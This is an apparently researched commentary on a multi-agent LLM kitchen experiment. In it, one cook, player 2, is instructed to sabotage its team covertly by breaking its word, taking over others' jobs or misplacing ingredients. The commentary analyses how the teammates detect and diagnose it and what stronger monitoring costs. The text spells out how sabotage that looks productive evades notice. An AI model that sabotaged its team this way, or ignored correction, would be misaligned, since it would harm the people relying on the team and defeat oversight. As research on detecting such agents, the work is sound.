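The kitchen comes from *Overcooked*, a video game in which players prepare and serve dishes together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for research in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In it, two cooks make soup by putting three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook and serve it. Heo and colleagues extended this version to four cooks and an onion-and-tomato soup. Player 1 fetches onions and player 2 fetches tomatoes. Player 3 slices both and carries the slices to a pot, and player 4 cooks and serves the soup. Cooking only one kind of slice makes the wrong soup, which the team has to throw away.

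A round lasts 180 seconds and allows at most 250 actions. All four cooks run on GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The experiment uses three maps, four kinds of team and two sets of monitoring instructions, with 30 rounds of each combination, or 720 in total. In the main experiment, the culprit is always player 2.

| Kind of team | What player 2 does | What its teammates have to compare |
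|---|---|---|
| No culprit | Its own job | – |
| Broken word | Agrees to one task and does another | Its words and its next action |
| Job invasion | Does its own job and parts of other players' jobs | Who is doing whose job |
| Slowed line | Leaves ingredients in inconvenient places | Where items end up over time |

The four cooks see the whole map and a record of everyone's recent actions, but not their teammates' instructions. In *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), only one of the two cooks knows the recipe, and the program rejects invalid actions and explains the error. In the four-cook kitchen, everyone knows the recipe, and the program lets player 2 slice or cook even though those are other players' jobs.

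Only the prompt assigns the jobs. It tells each cook to stick to its own job, with two exceptions. A cook may cover for a teammate whose long idleness is holding up the soup, and players 3 and 4 may help fetch ingredients at the start.

The cooks can agree on a plan before the round. During the round, a program checks for bottlenecks, so the agents don't have to spot every one themselves. When it finds one, it prompts an agent, which must then speak and address one teammate by name.

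### Naming the culprit and explaining the problem

Human coders read the messages from the 270 rounds that had a culprit and the ordinary monitoring instructions. For each message, they recorded whether it named the culprit, whether it described the problem and whether it gave a directive. A made-up example that does all three is "Player 2, you said you'd fetch tomatoes but you're carrying onions, so go to the tomato pile." A team got credit for combining these elements only if they appeared in a single message.

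| Culprit | Named the culprit | Name and diagnosis in one message | Name, diagnosis and directive in one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken word | 90% | 61% | 12% |
| Job invasion | 88% | 54% | 20% |
| Slowed line | 97% | 31% | 13% |

The high naming rates are weaker evidence of detection than they seem. Requests such as "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now" appear to count as naming the culprit, and the ordinary prompt requires an agent to address somebody. Each honest cook has three teammates to choose from. If it picked one at random, the chance that at least one of six messages would name the culprit is

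$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 0.91.$$

Player 2 also supplies half of the ingredients, so even a team without a culprit would probably address it often.

A more informative measure is the share of rounds in which a message also diagnosed the problem. When player 2 slowed the line, teams mostly repeated requests. In 64 of the 90 rounds, they sent the same request at least twice without adding information. Some messages mentioned a symptom, such as missing tomato slices, but not the cause, which was an item that player 2 had misplaced several steps earlier.

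Judging whether a message contains a diagnosis is also harder than spotting a name. Two coders independently labelled 81 of the rounds. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.89 for naming the culprit and 0.74 for giving a diagnosis. They disagreed most about messages that both described a problem and asked for help. The gap between 61% and 31% is too large for such disagreements to explain easily.

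A similar gap appears when a model looks for the cause of a failure afterwards, with no time pressure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of AI agent systems for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Given the complete logs, their standard method identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases but the decisive step in only 30.3%.

### An intruder that looks productive

A made-up round shows why job invasion is hard to diagnose. Player 2 fetches a tomato, which is its job, but then also slices it and carries the slice to a pot. Player 3 finds nothing to do at the board, and player 4 finds a pot with tomato but no onion. Player 4 might reasonably conclude that player 1 is too slow with the onions, or that player 3 has stopped slicing. Player 2 is hard to suspect because it is the busiest cook and each of its actions moves an ingredient closer to the pot.

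In this report's terms, player 2 is taking over its partners' tasks. Teams averaged 6.3 soups when it did this, modestly fewer than the 7.4 they averaged when no player misbehaved. Output fell on all three maps, but none of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Heo and colleagues describe two phases in these conversations. At first, the players spread the blame across the team. Later, they discuss who owns which job and are more likely to name player 2 and describe the problem in the same message. Messages that do both therefore tend to come later in the round than they do when player 2 breaks its word.

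In one example message from the later phase, a cook tells player 2 to "just handle the right pot" because the speaker is taking care of the tomatoes, and adds that "we each do our own". But tomatoes are player 2's job, and the pots belong to player 4. The team may have divided the work differently before the round. If it hadn't, the speaker assigned player 4's job to player 2 and kept player 2's job, in a message that was supposed to restore the roles.

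The rules about helping also make an intruder harder to recognise. In a small test, Heo and colleagues put the intruder in different positions on the team, with 15 rounds per position. Teammates first named it after about 50 actions when it was player 1 or 2, but after about 70 when it was player 3 or 4. Players 3 and 4 are allowed to help others at the start, so their early intrusions look like permitted help.

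A script without access to the hidden instructions could detect the difference more easily. It counted how often player 2 used another player's station, or blocked it while a teammate was on the way. The intruder did this in 30.8% of the relevant steps, compared with 2.7% for player 2 in a team with no culprit. Some of that 2.7% may be permitted help, so actual violations by a cook with ordinary instructions were probably rarer.

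The same script found intrusions in only 4.2% of steps when player 2 was breaking its word. This is surprising because player 2 was supposed to avoid its own job by doing another player's. Either it often failed to do so, or the script missed many cases. So the three kinds of misbehaviour may overlap more than the figures suggest.

### Do better messages help the team recover?

Heo and colleagues conclude that teams recover only when one message both names the culprit and diagnoses the problem. They attribute this to the kitchen continuing to run while the agents talk. In an ordinary conversation, a vague complaint can lead to a question and then a clearer answer, but here every extra message takes time.

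The argument makes sense, but the scores support it only weakly. The paper reports the average number of soups for all teams that named the culprit and for the smaller group that also diagnosed the problem. Readers can use these averages to work out roughly how the teams that named the culprit but didn't diagnose the problem did.

| Culprit | Soups when teams only named it | Soups when a message also diagnosed the problem | Difference |
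|---|---|---|---|
| Broken word | 4.8 (26 rounds) | 6.4 (55 rounds) | 1.6 |
| Job invasion | 5.9 (30 rounds) | 6.4 (49 rounds) | 0.5 |
| Slowed line | 4.6 (59 rounds) | 5.0 (28 rounds) | 0.4 |

Scores typically varied by two or three soups between rounds, so the differences for job invasion and the slowed line could easily be due to chance. Only the difference for the broken word is fairly convincing.

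Even there, the message may not have caused the better score. In about 11 rounds, a team facing a broken promise sent a message with a name, a diagnosis and a directive. Those teams averaged 8.7 soups, while teams with no culprit averaged 7.4. Good communication might limit the damage a culprit does, but it is hard to see how it could make a team do better than one with no culprit. Perhaps these rounds were going well anyway, which would make a single fault easier to spot and describe. With so few rounds, the high average could also be luck.

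The instructions given to player 2, the culprit, also prevented it from changing its behavior when a teammate objected, so any directive to it was bound to fail. A message could help only if the other three cooks used it to work around the problem. Teams sent a message with all three parts in only 12% to 20% of rounds, but going without one may not have hurt them much.

An honest but confused agent might respond to correction differently from this cook. In the bomb game, an expert that told the solver to check the manual sometimes stopped after the solver pointed out that it didn't have one. The kitchen results are therefore a poor guide to how well teammates can correct this kind of confusion.

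Researchers could test the effect of the message by saving a game just before a cook speaks. They could then continue the saved game three times: once with a message that only names player 2, once with a message that also gives the diagnosis, and once with the same information split between two messages. If the team made more soup after the combined message, the difference would be due to the wording.

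### The same kitchen with other models

Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other GPT-5.4 models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table gives the average number of soups and how many actions passed before a teammate first named the culprit.

| Model | No culprit | Broken word | Job invasion | Slowed line | Actions before naming: job invasion | Actions before naming: slowed line |
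|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 47 | 79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.4 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 42 | 77 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 4.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 73 | 112 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 49 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.9 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 55 | 92 |

Slowing the line did the most damage with every model and took the longest to draw an accusation. With the two strongest GPT models, taking over other players' jobs did less damage than breaking a promise, but with the other three models it did more. Taking over jobs reduced the number of soups by about 15% with GPT-5.4-mini and about 35% with GPT-5.4-nano.

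The results don't fully support the theory behind the experiment, which predicts that a player breaking its word should be the easiest violation to notice because it involves only that player's words and actions. In four of the five models, teammates named the intruder slightly sooner than the player that broke its word. However, for the reasons above, when teammates name a player is a poor measure of when they notice the violation.

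GPT-5.4 made fewer soups than the smaller model in its family, even without a culprit. Heo and colleagues suggest, based on early logs, that it spent too much of the round deliberating in chat.

### The cost of closer monitoring

Because teams rarely diagnosed the slowed line, Heo and colleagues gave the honest cooks stronger monitoring instructions. These told them to name the responsible player, state the problem and give a directive whenever progress was clearly too slow. The table shows the average number of soups for GPT-5.4-mini, the only model they tested this way. The last column comes from the model comparison above.

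| Team | Ordinary instructions | Stronger instructions | Ordinary instructions, model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| No culprit | 8.0 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Broken word | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Job invasion | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Slowed line | 2.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |

Stronger monitoring helped when a culprit took over other players' jobs or slowed the line, but it made no clear difference when a culprit broke its word. It also reduced the output of the team with no culprit by three soups, or 37.5%. In the model comparison, the most harmful culprit reduced the output of a team with ordinary instructions by about the same amount.

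Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common culprits are. If monitoring gains $g$ soups when there is a culprit and costs $c$ soups when there isn't, it pays off only if the share of teams with a culprit is greater than

$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

This is $3.0/(3.0+2.1)$, or about 59%, for the slowed line and $3.0/(3.0+1.5)$, or about 67%, for job invasion. Few people would run a team of agents if they expected most such teams to contain a saboteur.

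The gains from stronger monitoring may also be smaller than they look. With ordinary instructions, teams facing the slowed line averaged 2.7 soups in the monitoring test but 4.7 in the model comparison. In the message data, the 87 teams that named this culprit also averaged 4.7. The monitoring test used only 30 pairs of rounds for each kind of team, and those rounds may have been unusually bad. Compared with the higher figures, stronger monitoring gained almost nothing against job invasion or the slowed line. Teams without a culprit did worse under stronger monitoring whichever figure is used for comparison. They averaged 5.0 soups, well below both averages with ordinary instructions, 8.0 and 7.4.

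A harder map wouldn't easily explain the mismatch, because the teams without a culprit did better in the monitoring test than in the model comparison.

The stronger instructions also changed several things at once. They called for a more complete message, but they also listed the three kinds of misbehaviour the researchers had planted, so the cooks knew what to look for. Any gain could have come from that list alone. The stronger instructions also dropped the ordinary suggestion that a cook might step in itself when repeated requests had failed. The coders labelled only messages sent under the ordinary instructions, so there is no measure of how much the stronger ones changed the messages.

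Heo and colleagues attribute the loss to the time spent on accusations, which interrupt the work of both the speaker and the accused. In the chat logs, cooks treat ordinary delays as a teammate's failure. GPT-5.4's long deliberations also suggest that talking takes up a lot of time in this game.

But vigilance can lower success even when talking takes no time, because it can lead models to ignore good advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models an adviser while they chose websites, second-hand goods or changes to a program. Warning the models that the advice might be manipulative raised success by 18.1 percentage points when the adviser was malicious, but lowered it by 15.6 points when the adviser was honest. A more elaborate method, which estimated how far to trust the adviser, raised success by 36.4 points with a malicious adviser and lowered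 it by 17.2 points with an honest one.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) told a team of three programming agents to challenge each other's work. When no agent was faulty, this lowered the team's score only slightly, from 76.2% to 74.6%, or about three of the 164 problems. When one agent was faulty, it raised the score from 43.3% to 70.7%. The models were older, but the task probably mattered more to these results. The agents took turns, so a challenge didn't hold up anyone's work, and they could check a suspicion against the program code.

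### Blaming an innocent cook

Heo and colleagues coded messages only from rounds with a culprit, so they can't report how often a team without one accuses somebody. That is the most useful missing number. The lost soups and chat logs show that false accusations happen under the stronger instructions, but not how often or whom the cooks blame.

Without that rate, a team can look good at finding culprits when it just tends to blame the same member. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain and planted faults at one of five companies, choosing each equally often. When a required record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini agents blamed the first company in 95% of episodes. They would have seemed almost perfect if the fault had always been there. The kitchen experiment has a similar problem because the culprit is nearly always player 2, so a habit of blaming player 2 could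 pass for detection. Teammates also named the intruder in a small test that put it in other positions, which is some evidence against such a habit.

A separate judge may not catch false accusations either. Arslan had another model read the agents' reports and decide whether anything had gone wrong. In episodes without a fault, this judge never blamed anyone if no agent had raised an alarm. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the judge named an innocent company in 34.4% of episodes with GPT-4.1 Mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. An evaluator that read only the kitchen chat might likewise repeat the cooks' mistakes.

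False blame can do more harm than an interruption if the accused agent believes it. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) wrongly accused agents of causing a problem after the agents had finished a task correctly or inherited correct work. The worst of the 14 models damaged the correct work in 60.06% of runs. Those agents had no way to determine for themselves whether the accusation was true. A cook can check the map, but if it accepts the blame, it might still leave a job it was doing well.

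A program could do much of the monitoring for job invasion, and the cooks could keep working until it flagged someone. Suppose it flags a cook after three intrusions into other players' jobs in 20 relevant steps. At the rates Heo and colleagues measured, and if each step were independent, it would catch about 97% of intruders and wrongly flag about 2% of honest cooks. Real intrusions probably come in clusters, so the error rates would be somewhat different, and checking repeatedly during a round would produce more false alarms.
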